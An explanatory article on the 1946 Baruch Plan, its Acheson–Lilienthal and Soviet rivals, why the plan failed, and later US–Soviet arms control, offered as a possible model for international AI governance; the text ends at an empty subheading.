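# The Baruch Plan and Cold War arms control as models for governing AI

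## What were the Baruch Plan and Cold War arms control?

The Baruch Plan was a US proposal to the United Nations in June 1946 to place atomic energy and the atomic bomb under an international authority. It failed, and a nuclear arms race followed. "Cold War arms control" usually refers to the narrower agreements that Washington and Moscow made from 1963 onwards. These limited certain weapons, or certain activities involving them, while both sides kept large arsenals.

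People cite both episodes in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), but they draw opposite conclusions. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, used this history in 2023 to argue for international limits on AI. Opponents of such limits cite the same history as evidence that rival powers will not accept limits on a technology this important.

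The 1940s are relevant to AI because atomic energy had both peaceful and military uses, and the two strongest states distrusted each other and feared a race. Many people see the same elements in AI, with China in the place of the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the years 1944 to 1951, add that the period was unusual because influential people in the only state with the bomb seriously considered giving up their monopoly. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, quotes a historian at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs, who asks, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?"

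### International control and arms control

In the 1940s, the term for governing atomic weapons internationally was "international control". Zaidi and Dafoe define it broadly as international regulation of atomic weapons and of the science, technology and materials behind them. American officials proposed a stronger form in 1946, in which an international body would have binding powers over states and would own or manage every plant and stockpile from which a government could make a bomb.

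Arms control, a term that took on its present meaning around 1960, lets states keep their weapons. Two states that remain rivals agree on how many missiles each may deploy, or where each may test, and each continues to build, own and command its own forces within those limits. International control replaces national possession instead of regulating it. Under international control, the Soviet Union could have no atomic bombs and would not run the plants that could produce them, while under arms control it could have a number negotiated with its rival.

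The later negotiators had much more modest aims than the Baruch Plan, so the claim that arms control succeeded where the plan had failed needs some care.

### The attempt at international control, 1944–1949

International control of the atomic bomb was proposed before the bomb was first used. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both men to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks. In September, two senior managers of American wartime science, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up with the United States within four years. A committee under the secretary of war took up international control in May 1945, largely at Bush and Conant's prompting, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US House of Representatives. The United States tested a bomb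 in July, dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August and another on Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August.

On 15 November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada, the partners in the wartime atomic bomb project, declared that they would share the basic science with all nations. They would withhold the industrial know-how, most of which could also be used to make bombs, until safeguards existed, and they suggested a UN commission to work out those safeguards. The Soviet government agreed at a conference in Moscow in December. Its cooperation surprised the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, but the U.S. Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts that the Soviets insisted the commission answer to the Security Council on matters of security. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, as did the United States, Britain, France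 and China. The General Assembly decided by majority, and most of its members were closer to Washington. The Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946 without a dissenting vote.

Washington now needed a policy to bring to it. Byrnes had appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his under secretary, and the committee engaged five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos, led their thinking. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), dated 16 March, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's bomb-making materials and carry out all dangerous atomic work itself.

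President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American case. Baruch kept the Authority and added punishment for violators. In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech to the Commission on 14 June, Baruch (1946) insisted that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working.

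Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented his own text, the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). It would have outlawed atomic weapons and required their owners to destroy them within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Controls would have come afterwards, and the veto would have stayed. This was disarmament, as distinct from both international control and arms control. It would have banned the weapon without putting the technology under international ownership or setting an agreed ceiling. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy, so at first only it would have had to give anything up.

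Six months of committee work did little to narrow the dispute. The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved* (1946) reported that the Commission approved the American plan in principle on 20 December by ten votes to none. Poland abstained, and Gromyko had withdrawn from the discussion. Modern accounts disagree about the formal vote, which came ten days later, on 30 December. Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council, while the U.S. Department of Energy dates it to 31 December.

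Documents from the time settle both points. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported for the New York Herald Tribune that the Atomic Energy Commission voted at 3.27 in the afternoon on 30 December. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled the same result home that evening, with ten in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Truman (1947), in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, congratulated Baruch on acceptance "by the Commission". The confusion is understandable because the Commission consisted of the members of the Security Council plus Canada, and the motion was to adopt a report for submission to the Council by 31 December.

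The distinction has some substance, because the ten votes did not create a treaty. They sent recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block them. Kihss called the veto over punishments the only major point of difference, which now seems too hopeful. The Australian cable lists two further Soviet objections: that the report did not clearly put the control system under the Security Council, and that a ban on atomic weapons should come first.

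The Council sent the matter back to the Commission in March 1947. The Commission produced two more reports, and in the second, in May 1948, it conceded that the talks had reached a stalemate. The Soviet Union did not veto the plan until 22 June 1948, when the Council voted nine to two for an American resolution approving it, with the Soviet Union and Soviet Ukraine against. The U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the United States Representative* (1948), which gave instructions for the debate, called a Soviet vote in favor "unlikely" and set out in advance how to carry the reports to the General Assembly after a veto. The Assembly endorsed the majority plan that November, to no practical effect, and the talks lapsed a year later.

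By then the American monopoly was over. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, a little under five years after Bush and Conant had given their estimate of four. (Some chronologies, Wu's among them, give 23 September, which is the day Truman announced the test.)

### The agreements of 1963 to 2010

With two nuclear powers, the number of bombs grew quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe put the total at fewer than 20 in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in 1955. Britain first tested an atomic bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

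Instead of an international authority, the two governments relied on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that the retaliation would be unbearable. This works only if enough of the victim's weapons would survive a first strike, so during the 1960s both sides put missiles into hardened silos and submarines. The result was mutual assured destruction, in which either side could destroy the other even after being struck first. Neither government was then going to hand its weapons to anyone. Both could still want a cheaper or less accident-prone standoff that involved fewer other countries, and the agreements below had these more limited aims. The years given are when each agreement was signed.

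| Year | Agreement | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and left underground tests legal |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Bound states without nuclear weapons never to acquire them, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks |
| 1972 | Interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) | Froze the number of US and Soviet launchers for long-range ballistic missiles for five years |
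| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Confined each side's missile defences to two sites, with no more than 100 interceptors at each |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Eliminated US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres |
| 1991 | Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) | Cut each side to 6,000 long-range warheads, under the treaty's counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers |
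| 2010 | New START | Lowered the ceiling for the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each |

The NPT differs from the other agreements because it is unequal by design. Non-proliferation means stopping a weapon from spreading to states that do not yet have it, so the treaty recognised five nuclear-armed states, those that had tested a weapon before 1967, and asked all others not to acquire one. It also gave a larger role to the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. Summerscales describes the agency as a weaker version of the authority that Baruch had proposed, because it only inspects and regulates nuclear facilities, whereas the authority would have owned them.

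The ABM Treaty restricted defences against missiles because of the logic of mutual assured destruction. If one side could shoot down most of the missiles that survived its own first strike, it might be tempted to strike first, and the other side would build more missiles in response. Limiting defences reduces both the temptation to strike and the reason to build. Baruch had told the Commission in 1946 that against the atomic bomb "adequate defense does not exist", and had given this as a reason to take the bomb away from nations altogether. In 1972 the two governments agreed to keep defences roughly that inadequate, and based their security on it.

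All of these treaties raised the problem of verification, or how each party could check that the others were complying. Baruch's scheme would have made much of this checking simpler because only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so anyone else found running one would be in violation. Under arms control, both sides could still lawfully make the weapons, so someone had to count them. Soviet leaders resisted foreign inspectors for decades. The 1972 agreements therefore relied on "national technical means", a state's own satellites and sensors, which can count missile silos without anyone crossing a border. The INF Treaty of 1987 went further and let each side's inspectors into the other's missile bases.

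Americans were already looking for lessons in the failure of 1946 during these negotiations. Congress published Wu's study in August 1972, three months after SALT I and the ABM Treaty were signed. In the foreword, Clement Zablocki, the congressman whose subcommittee had sponsored the study, recommended the history of the Baruch Plan as preparation for the next round of talks with the Soviet Union.

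## How would the 1946 plans have worked?

The first proposals for international control, as summarised by Zaidi and Dafoe, relied on openness and inspection. In July 1944 Bohr called for a complete exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but did not say how either would work. Bush and Conant added inspectors from an international organisation that September. In November 1945 Bush introduced stages, beginning with scientific exchange, then inspection, and finally the conversion of the United States' bombs to peaceful use. A month later, a State Department committee under Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky revised this so that one stage could begin before the previous one was complete.

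The five consultants behind the Acheson–Lilienthal report also started from inspection, but within weeks they had given up on it as the main safeguard. They concluded unanimously in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) that a ban on atomic weapons enforced only by inspectors offered no prospect of security, and they based the rest of their design on that conclusion.

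### Why inspection alone would fail

The explosive in an atomic bomb can be either uranium-235 (U-235) or plutonium. U-235 is a rare form of uranium that very large plants have to separate from the common form. Plutonium forms inside a reactor running on ordinary uranium. A state that wants electricity therefore follows much the same steps as a state that wants bombs until late in the process, using the same ore and the same kinds of plant. If a treaty bans only the bomb, an inspector at a reactor sees nothing illegal and has to judge what the operator intends to do with the plutonium.

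The consultants cited an estimate that one plant for separating U-235 would need 300 inspectors. These inspectors would have to check accounts and instruments, question staff of every rank, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else. They also doubted that able people would take the job, because inspectors would have a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Inspectors who did no research would soon fall behind the people they were watching, and could not search for a factory "of whose principle of design and operation one has never heard".

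The 1946 planners worried most about rivalry between states. Even a government that meant to keep the agreement would suspect its rival of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start its own secret programme. Inspectors could do little about this suspicion as long as each state ran its own dangerous nuclear plants.

The consultants still regarded inspection as vital. They wanted to reduce the task until inspectors could manage it.

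### Ownership from the mine onward

Barnard and colleagues' solution was to change what counted as a violation. The Atomic Development Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world, and would do all the mining and refining itself. If anyone else opened a mine, in their words, "the mere fact of their mining or possessing it becomes illegal". The mine itself would be a "red light", whatever the ore was for. The same rule would apply to a reactor that made plutonium. Inspectors would only have to find out whether a plant existed, which is much easier than establishing its purpose.

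The plans depended on every bomb-maker needing the same material. The consultants were confident that uranium was that material, because it is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also be turned into bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. The consultants claimed only that these facts would hold for the next decade or two.

The consultants knew that uranium was fairly widespread, but they thought rich concentrations occurred only under special conditions, which would limit the area the Authority had to survey. Summerscales names Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo and Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia as two of the few sources then known to yield ore good enough for weapons. By the 1950s uranium had proved more abundant than experts had believed, and he judges that control of the mines was no longer workable. An unauthorised mine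 would still have been illegal, but the Authority would have had far more ground to watch.

Besides mines, a secret programme would need refineries, production plants and a weapons laboratory, and the consultants thought nobody could hide the whole chain. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might then ask the state concerned to let the Authority in. The consultants offered this only as an idea for further study.

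The Authority would also do research, including on atomic explosives. Only an organisation at the front of the field would recognise a new route to the bomb, and it would need interesting work to attract good staff. The consultants thought an agency that only did policing would draw the kind of men who had joined the Prohibition squads. They hoped the Authority would attract recruits as the young airlines had.

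### What states could keep

An activity was "dangerous" if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or U-235, and turning these into a weapon. Uranium mining therefore counted as dangerous, even though it is only the first step in making a bomb. The Authority would have a monopoly on mining and refining, U-235 separation, plutonium production and weapons research.

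States, companies and universities could do the rest under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine and run small research reactors. With somewhat more supervision, they could also run power stations of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts. The Authority would own the fuel and lease it to them, and the lease would give the Authority's staff a right of entry. The Authority would also review each reactor's design, for example to make sure that there was no space where uranium or thorium could be inserted to produce new bomb material. Its engineers would visit to give technical advice and would see what was going on.

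The licensed power stations would run on fuel from the Authority's own reactors, which would also generate power while making the fuel. The consultants estimated that every kilowatt from a "safe" reactor required about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so an international monopoly would run about half of any large atomic power industry. They admitted they had not worked out what an international body would do with so much electricity inside national economies. The Authority would also have to keep redrawing the boundary between safe and dangerous as the technology changed.

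### Denatured fuel

The fuel for these national reactors was to be "denatured", meaning that the bomb material would be mixed with another isotope of the same element. The mixture still works in a reactor but is much less suitable for a bomb. Isotopes of an element differ in atomic weight but have the same chemistry, so no ordinary chemical process can separate them. A state that wanted to recover the explosive would need a smaller version of the huge separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The consultants estimated that a state that diverted the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs from it, but they warned that better weapon designs could change this.

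Public discussion overstated the protection that denaturing offered. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime Manhattan Project to build the bomb, called together twelve of its scientists, including Oppenheimer. The State Department issued their statement on 9 April 1946, twelve days after publishing the report by Barnard and colleagues. The scientists wrote that building separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. A state that already had such plants would need only months. In some cases denatured material could be used in a bomb without further processing, though the bomb would be much less effective. They advised against counting on even a year's delay unless there was reasonable assurance that no separation plants existed.

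The problem was worse with plutonium. The lecture notes in Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* explain that the denaturing isotopes, plutonium-240 and plutonium-242, spontaneously give off neutrons that can set off too early a bomb as simple as the one used on Nagasaki. Bomb designers had proposed ways around this before the first test in July 1945, and American tests in the late 1940s showed that the improved designs worked. Zaidi and Dafoe's conclusion that denaturing is not technically possible is about right for plutonium but overstated for uranium, since a state with diluted uranium still has to enrich it before it can build a bomb.

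The error mattered because power stations were the most valuable thing states were to keep. If their fuel could be turned into bombs within months, the Authority would have had to run the stations itself or watch them constantly, and the consultants had set out to avoid constant watching.

### Strategic balance and the seizure of a plant

The Authority's plants would have to be located in individual countries, and a host country could seize them. The consultants did not think the Authority could defend the plants against the host's army, and a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. They relied instead on where the plants were built. The charter would require plants and stockpiles to be spread among countries to maintain a "strategic balance". If one state seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs and could start making bombs too. The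 seizure would also give them an unmistakable warning well before the first new bomb was ready.

The amount of warning this would give was uncertain. In his June speech, Baruch estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized a working plant might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. By building plants around the world, the Authority would have let any host willing to break the agreement build a bomb sooner, but other governments would have learned of the breach the day it happened. The consultants thought this trade-off worthwhile because they believed the American monopoly would end within five to twenty years anyway.

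The reasoning resembles that of later nuclear deterrence, but with factories rather than missiles as the deterrent. It also explains why the Soviet Union would have received its own plants. The consultants wrote that as long as all the dangerous plants were in the United States, other nations could rely for security only on America's peaceful intentions or on their own secret projects.

### The order of stages

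Reaching this balance would take years, and Barnard and colleagues settled only part of the timetable. Control of raw materials had to come first because everything else depended on it. The Authority would then take over production plants, and later weapons research. The United States would disclose its secrets in a similar order, starting with the theoretical knowledge needed for the negotiations. It would share most of the remaining science once the Authority existed, industrial know-how when the Authority began production, and how to build the bomb last. Acheson's committee calculated that the first disclosures might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five.

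The plan set no date for the end of American bomb production. Acheson's committee noted in its covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop production when it made the proposal, or even when the Authority opened. It had to stop "at some stage", and the American government would decide when. The consultants assured American readers that if the scheme collapsed halfway, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position", which Soviet readers would have had less reason to welcome.

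### What Baruch changed

Baruch kept most of these arrangements. His fourteen points included an Authority in charge of dangerous work, leased fuel, plants distributed around the world and the rule that an unauthorised plant was itself the danger signal. He also told the Commission that the public had overestimated denaturing as a safeguard.

His main change concerned what would happen after a violation. The consultants had designed a warning system, and left other states to respond "alone or in concert". Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", with penalties written into the treaty. He listed five offences:

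- possessing or using an atomic bomb
- possessing or separating material fit for one
- seizing the Authority's property
- interfering with its work
- running a dangerous project without its licence

Baruch suggested that individuals could be held responsible, as Nazi leaders were at the Nuremberg trials. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams, 2005), a short history for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended.

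The Baruch Plan removed the veto over punishments because any of the five states that held one could otherwise have blocked its own punishment. Baruch argued that there would be too little warning of an attack to allow for debate: "The bomb does not wait upon debate." Time's report on the session, *Faces to the Sun*, described delegates privately criticising the clause as "unrealistic". Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value, because once the agreement had broken down, the only real sanction would have been a threat of war. A veto at the UN could not have stopped the United States from making that threat.

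Zaidi and Dafoe identify two further changes, but Baruch's own text only partly supports them. They write that he insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. The Soviet Union would have revealed secret information while the United States gave up little, and the Americans could then have withdrawn, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". Baruch actually asked for information on world supplies of uranium and thorium, including American ones, and the consultants had already made raw materials the Authority's first task. The Soviet Union would still have had to open its territory while American bombs stayed where they were, but Baruch inherited much of this imbalance from the earlier report.

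Zaidi and Dafoe say Baruch also moved mining and refining from the Authority to private industry. His speech was vaguer. It kept uranium under the Authority's "dominion", left the exact form of control to depend on the deposit, and asked for as little interference as possible with existing private and state arrangements. That would at least have allowed private mining, which would have weakened the consultants' best idea, that any mine outside the Authority's control is itself a warning sign. Once some companies may lawfully mine uranium, inspectors have to go back to checking where the ore goes.

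Zaidi and Dafoe suggest Baruch wanted to protect business, limit the American loss if the Soviet Union cheated, and avoid looking like a "messenger boy" for other people's work. Baruch himself cited the failure of earlier treaties that had renounced weapons without any means of enforcement. He also called for more than an atomic authority could have provided, saying that a country giving up a winning weapon needed a guarantee against other weapons too, and perhaps against war itself.

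### Gromyko's ban

Gromyko wanted the ban on atomic weapons to come before any controls. The Australian delegation to the United Nations reported to Canberra that he argued, in support of this order, that distrust would grow as long as states kept producing weapons of mass destruction.

According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from June 1946, each state would have six months to pass laws with severe penalties for violations, and any country could sign the treaty, whether or not it belonged to the United Nations. Zaidi and Dafoe write that a breach would count as a crime against humanity but would be punished under domestic law. This would have left a government that deliberately broke the treaty responsible for punishing itself.

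Gromyko put forward a second text on the same day, the *Proposal concerning the organization of the work of the Commission* (1946). According to Zaidi and Dafoe, it called for two committees under the Security Council, one to organise the exchange of scientific information and the other to see that states kept the agreement. The veto would have applied to both.

Gromyko's plan was close to the arrangement the consultants had rejected in March. States would have kept their mines and reactors and promised not to make bombs with them. The United States could have destroyed its weapons on schedule and kept the plants to build more, while the Soviet Union could have worked towards its first bomb under cover of a civilian programme. But it did offer Moscow an early date for the end of the American arsenal, which neither American plan did.

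| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The Authority controls uranium and thorium from the mine onward and runs all dangerous plants | The Authority owns or manages dangerous activities; control of mines varies by deposit | States keep their own mines and plants |
| Inspection | Searches for illegal mines and plants; visits to licensed reactors | Much the same, with guaranteed access for the Authority's staff | A committee under the Security Council checks compliance |
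| Order of stages | Raw materials, then production plants, then weapons research | A working control system first, then American disarmament | Ban and destruction first, controls afterwards |
| Veto | Not settled | None over punishment for atomic violations | Applies to all atomic matters |
| Enforcement | Early warning, after which other states respond alone or together | Penalties fixed in the treaty | Penalties under each state's own law |
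| When US bombs go | At a later stage, with no date | Once controls and punishments are in effective operation | Within three months of the treaty's entry into force |

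## Why did the Baruch Plan fail?

The Soviet Union never accepted international ownership of atomic energy, and the United States never changed the core of its offer. Some historians think Joseph Stalin would have refused any deal. Others put more weight on American choices, such as the wish to keep the bomb, the order of the plan's stages or Baruch's handling of the talks. Two political scientists have since explained the failure more generally, arguing that inspections thorough enough to make an agreement credible would have endangered the country that admitted the inspectors.

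### Stalin's bomb

In August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, Stalin began a crash programme to build a bomb. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, argues in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Stalin also wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly in the meantime. He therefore had reason to criticise the American plan and propose a coherent alternative, whether or not he thought agreement was possible.

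Holloway quotes Gromyko, who said forty years after the talks that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". The admission is striking because Gromyko had presented the Soviet plan, but it is a late recollection, which Holloway takes from a book that Gromyko's son published in 2009. Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, so we cannot tell from this remark how Stalin would have responded to a president who was willing to give them up.

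Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on other historians, add that Stalin seems not to have feared the bomb's destructive power or an arms race. He expected to catch up, or to compensate with larger conventional forces. He opposed foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union and saw scientific exchange as a way to extract American knowledge.

For decades Western historians had almost no evidence from the Soviet side. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that he had relied on official statements, opaque military writing and whatever the US government released, until "things opened up" in the late 1980s. His Wilson Center article introduces eleven more documents, from Stalin's personal papers, which show him supervising the diplomacy closely. On 7 November 1946 his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals because they omitted international control. Molotov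 suggested adding permanent control, with special inspection bodies, under the Security Council. Stalin agreed two days later, commenting only that atomic inspection, being permanent, should be separate from inspection of general arms reductions.

The documents suggest that the Soviets proposed inspection bodies for tactical reasons, though the proposal might look like a missed opening. The Spectator's *Towards Atomic Control* (1946) had seen an opening a month earlier, when a Soviet representative signed a UN committee's finding that control was "technologically feasible". On 12 October, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. He wanted something more active than "passive defense". Molotov then told the General Assembly that the Baruch Plan was a device for preserving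 the American monopoly, and that the other side might answer with "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else". The later proposal for inspection bodies met Skobeltsyn's criticism but left the Soviet veto in place.

The new documents leave large gaps. Ten of the eleven date from 27 October to 19 December 1946, and the other from November 1948. They mostly concern drafting and tactics. None comes from June 1946, when Moscow was deciding how to answer Baruch, and Holloway does not report any in which Stalin considers accepting international ownership or giving up his own bomb. The argument that Stalin would have refused every offer rests mainly on his actions, especially the crash programme.

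### The American monopoly

Many American officials had their own reasons for preferring no agreement. The United States had demobilised, and its remaining forces could not have defended Western Europe against a Soviet invasion, so planners counted on the bomb instead. Others thought that even a short monopoly gave Washington leverage in diplomacy. Wu is sceptical of this in a study of the Baruch Plan, arguing that the bomb was too powerful for Washington to use in the disputes of those years.

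The longer the American nuclear monopoly was going to last, the more the United States would give up under the plan. From November 1945, General Groves usually predicted it would last twenty years, while Bush and Conant predicted four. In 1948, a year before the Soviet test, Groves was still comparing Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. He kept another reason for his estimate secret. The United States and its allies had been buying up uranium, and he claimed in December 1945 that they controlled 97% of the world's output. Outsiders could not challenge his estimate because they did not know it relied on this. Zaidi and Dafoe trace Truman's belief in a long monopoly directly to Groves.

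The researcher Carl Shulman calculated that the Soviet Union's output in 1946 was roughly fourteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project, so even a country devastated by the war could afford a bomb if its ruler insisted.

American officials were equally ill informed about their own arsenal. A January 1946 war plan assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven, and Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were. Officials therefore overestimated how large their advantage was and how long it would last.

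According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians largely conclude that Baruch and his advisers regarded their plan as the most the United States could safely offer. If the Soviet Union refused it, they preferred no agreement, because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. This explains well why the United States did not offer better terms, but it leaves open whether better terms would have persuaded Stalin.

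### Wallace's two cards

Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, thought the plan's terms were the problem. He argued that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: the Americans did not know how far Soviet atomic research had got or how much uranium and thorium the country had. These were "nothing like as powerful as our cards", which included bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases across half the globe. Yet the Baruch Plan asked Moscow to show both cards at the start, after which Washington would decide whether to continue.

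Wallace was right that the plan was imbalanced, but Baruch had inherited much of that imbalance from the Acheson–Lilienthal report, and the order of steps Gromyko proposed favored the Soviet Union just as heavily.

Zaidi and Dafoe regard the order of steps as a structural difficulty. Only the United States had the weapon, so almost any first step would have left either it or the Soviet Union vulnerable. Negotiators could have reduced the problem by exchanging smaller concessions at the same time, or by setting a date for the end of American bomb production, but the American plans set no date.

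### Baruch and the veto

Baruch used much of his authority on the veto, although Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all objected that it would hardly matter once a state had broken the treaty. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, the consultants had deliberately left enforcement out of their report because they did not want to suggest that the United States mistrusted the Soviet Union.

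Personal failings may also have contributed. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him, but soon regretted the choice and later wrote that Baruch needed "public recognition". Baruch brought in friends who knew little about atomic energy. He also repeatedly told the American public that his position on the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

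All this made the talks worse, but it only weakly explains why they failed. If the veto had no strategic value, the United States would have lost nothing by restoring it, and the Soviet Union would have gained very little. Stalin's scientists would still have been building a bomb, and inspectors would still have wanted to enter his factories.

### Spies, quarrels and propaganda

Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union worsened while the Americans wrote their plan. The two sides were already arguing over Poland, Romania and Germany. News of Soviet atomic spies broke in February 1946. That month George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent Washington his "Long Telegram", which described Soviet policy as inherently expansionist. In March the Soviet Union missed a deadline for withdrawing its troops from Iran. In April the embassy in Moscow warned the State Department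 that American scientists would bring "high-minded altruism" to a joint conference and might give away more than the government wished.

Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko give particular weight to espionage in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*. According to a review in Times Higher Education, they argue that publicity about the spying made it "political suicide" for Truman to trust the Soviet Union and give up the atomic monopoly, so the resulting plan was bound to fail. Other historians doubt that espionage changed American policy so much. The scandal may have hardened American terms in the spring of 1946, but it cannot explain Stalin's crash programme to build a bomb, which he had ordered the previous August.

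Some historians question whether either side was negotiating in earnest. Shane Maddock, for example, has described the Baruch Plan as a deliberate propaganda ploy. Zaidi and Dafoe are less sceptical. They think the framers of the Acheson–Lilienthal report sincerely believed it could work, but that by mid-1946 the US administration had lost hope and kept talking to blame the Soviet Union for the breakdown. They think Moscow had similar motives and also hoped to learn about the American programme.

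Given this timing, propaganda was more a result of the deadlock than its original cause. It still made agreement harder, because a government that expects to gain from its rival's refusal has little reason to make its offer easier to accept.

### The transparency–security trade-off

These explanations all depend on the people and events of the 1940s. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes an obstacle that could arise between almost any two rivals.

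Coe and Vaynman ask why states so often refuse to let rivals inspect their weapons. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and two rivals who expect to match each other's weapons could save money by agreeing to keep the same balance with fewer of them. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state can remove that fear by allowing inspections.

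Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. A visit to a military base, for example, may show them how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs a high enough chance of catching cheats to deter cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It must also meet the security requirement, which is that inspections don't reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack or to build up its own forces. The conflict between these two requirements is the transparency–security trade-off.

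In their formal model, state B might arm in secret and state A tries to detect it. B will keep an agreement only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, so it is also the most A can offer B as a reward. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapon than if A caught and punished B, k is the cost of an attempt, and δ, which is below 1, discounts future payoffs. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what B can expect to gain.

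Better detection raises τ and makes cheating less attractive, so each level of temptation to cheat requires a minimum τ. The security requirement sets a maximum τ, because A's prospects in a war improve as it sees more. When the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible, even if both states would be better off with one.

Two of the model's results bear on 1946. First, if inspection revealed only whether B was complying, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could admit more inspectors. Second, a total ban, which the 1946 plans sought, needs closer inspection than a ceiling, because a few hidden bombs matter much more when the treaty allows none than when it allows a hundred.

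#### A worked example

Suppose B has 20 industrial sites and might have hidden one secret plant at any of them. A visit always finds the plant if it is there, so each site visited adds five percentage points to A's chance of finding it. If A will accept no less than an 80% chance, it needs 16 visits.

B's generals think that opening more than 6 sites would expose the country's defences, so B allows at most 6 visits. Six visits would give A a 30% chance of finding a secret plant if there were one, and A insists on at least 16. No number of visits suits both, even if B is honest and has no secret plant.

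Now suppose A can check some of the sites by satellite. If satellites cover 10 sites, A can visit 6 of the others and so check 16 of the 20, the 80% it needs. But this works only if B does not know which sites the satellites cover. If B knows, it will put the plant at one of the other 10, where 6 visits give A only a 60% chance of finding it. If the satellites cover 13 sites, 6 visits to the remaining 7 give A a chance of about 86%, even if B knows which sites they are. If the satellites cover all 20, A does not need to send inspectors into B.

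A different agreement could also close the gap. If the treaty set a ceiling instead of a ban, A might accept odds of 30%, which would take 6 visits. If inspectors used an instrument that detected only the forbidden plant, B might allow all 16.

None of these solutions was available in 1946. There were no satellites, and the Americans wanted a ban they could trust completely. The Soviet Union was a closed country, and the United States, the only state with atomic bombs, could have used a map of Soviet industry to choose targets. Even under the Acheson–Lilienthal report, the Authority would have had to search Soviet territory for ore. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have given the United States enough information without the Soviet Union seeing it as a threat to its existence.

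#### Evidence from other negotiations

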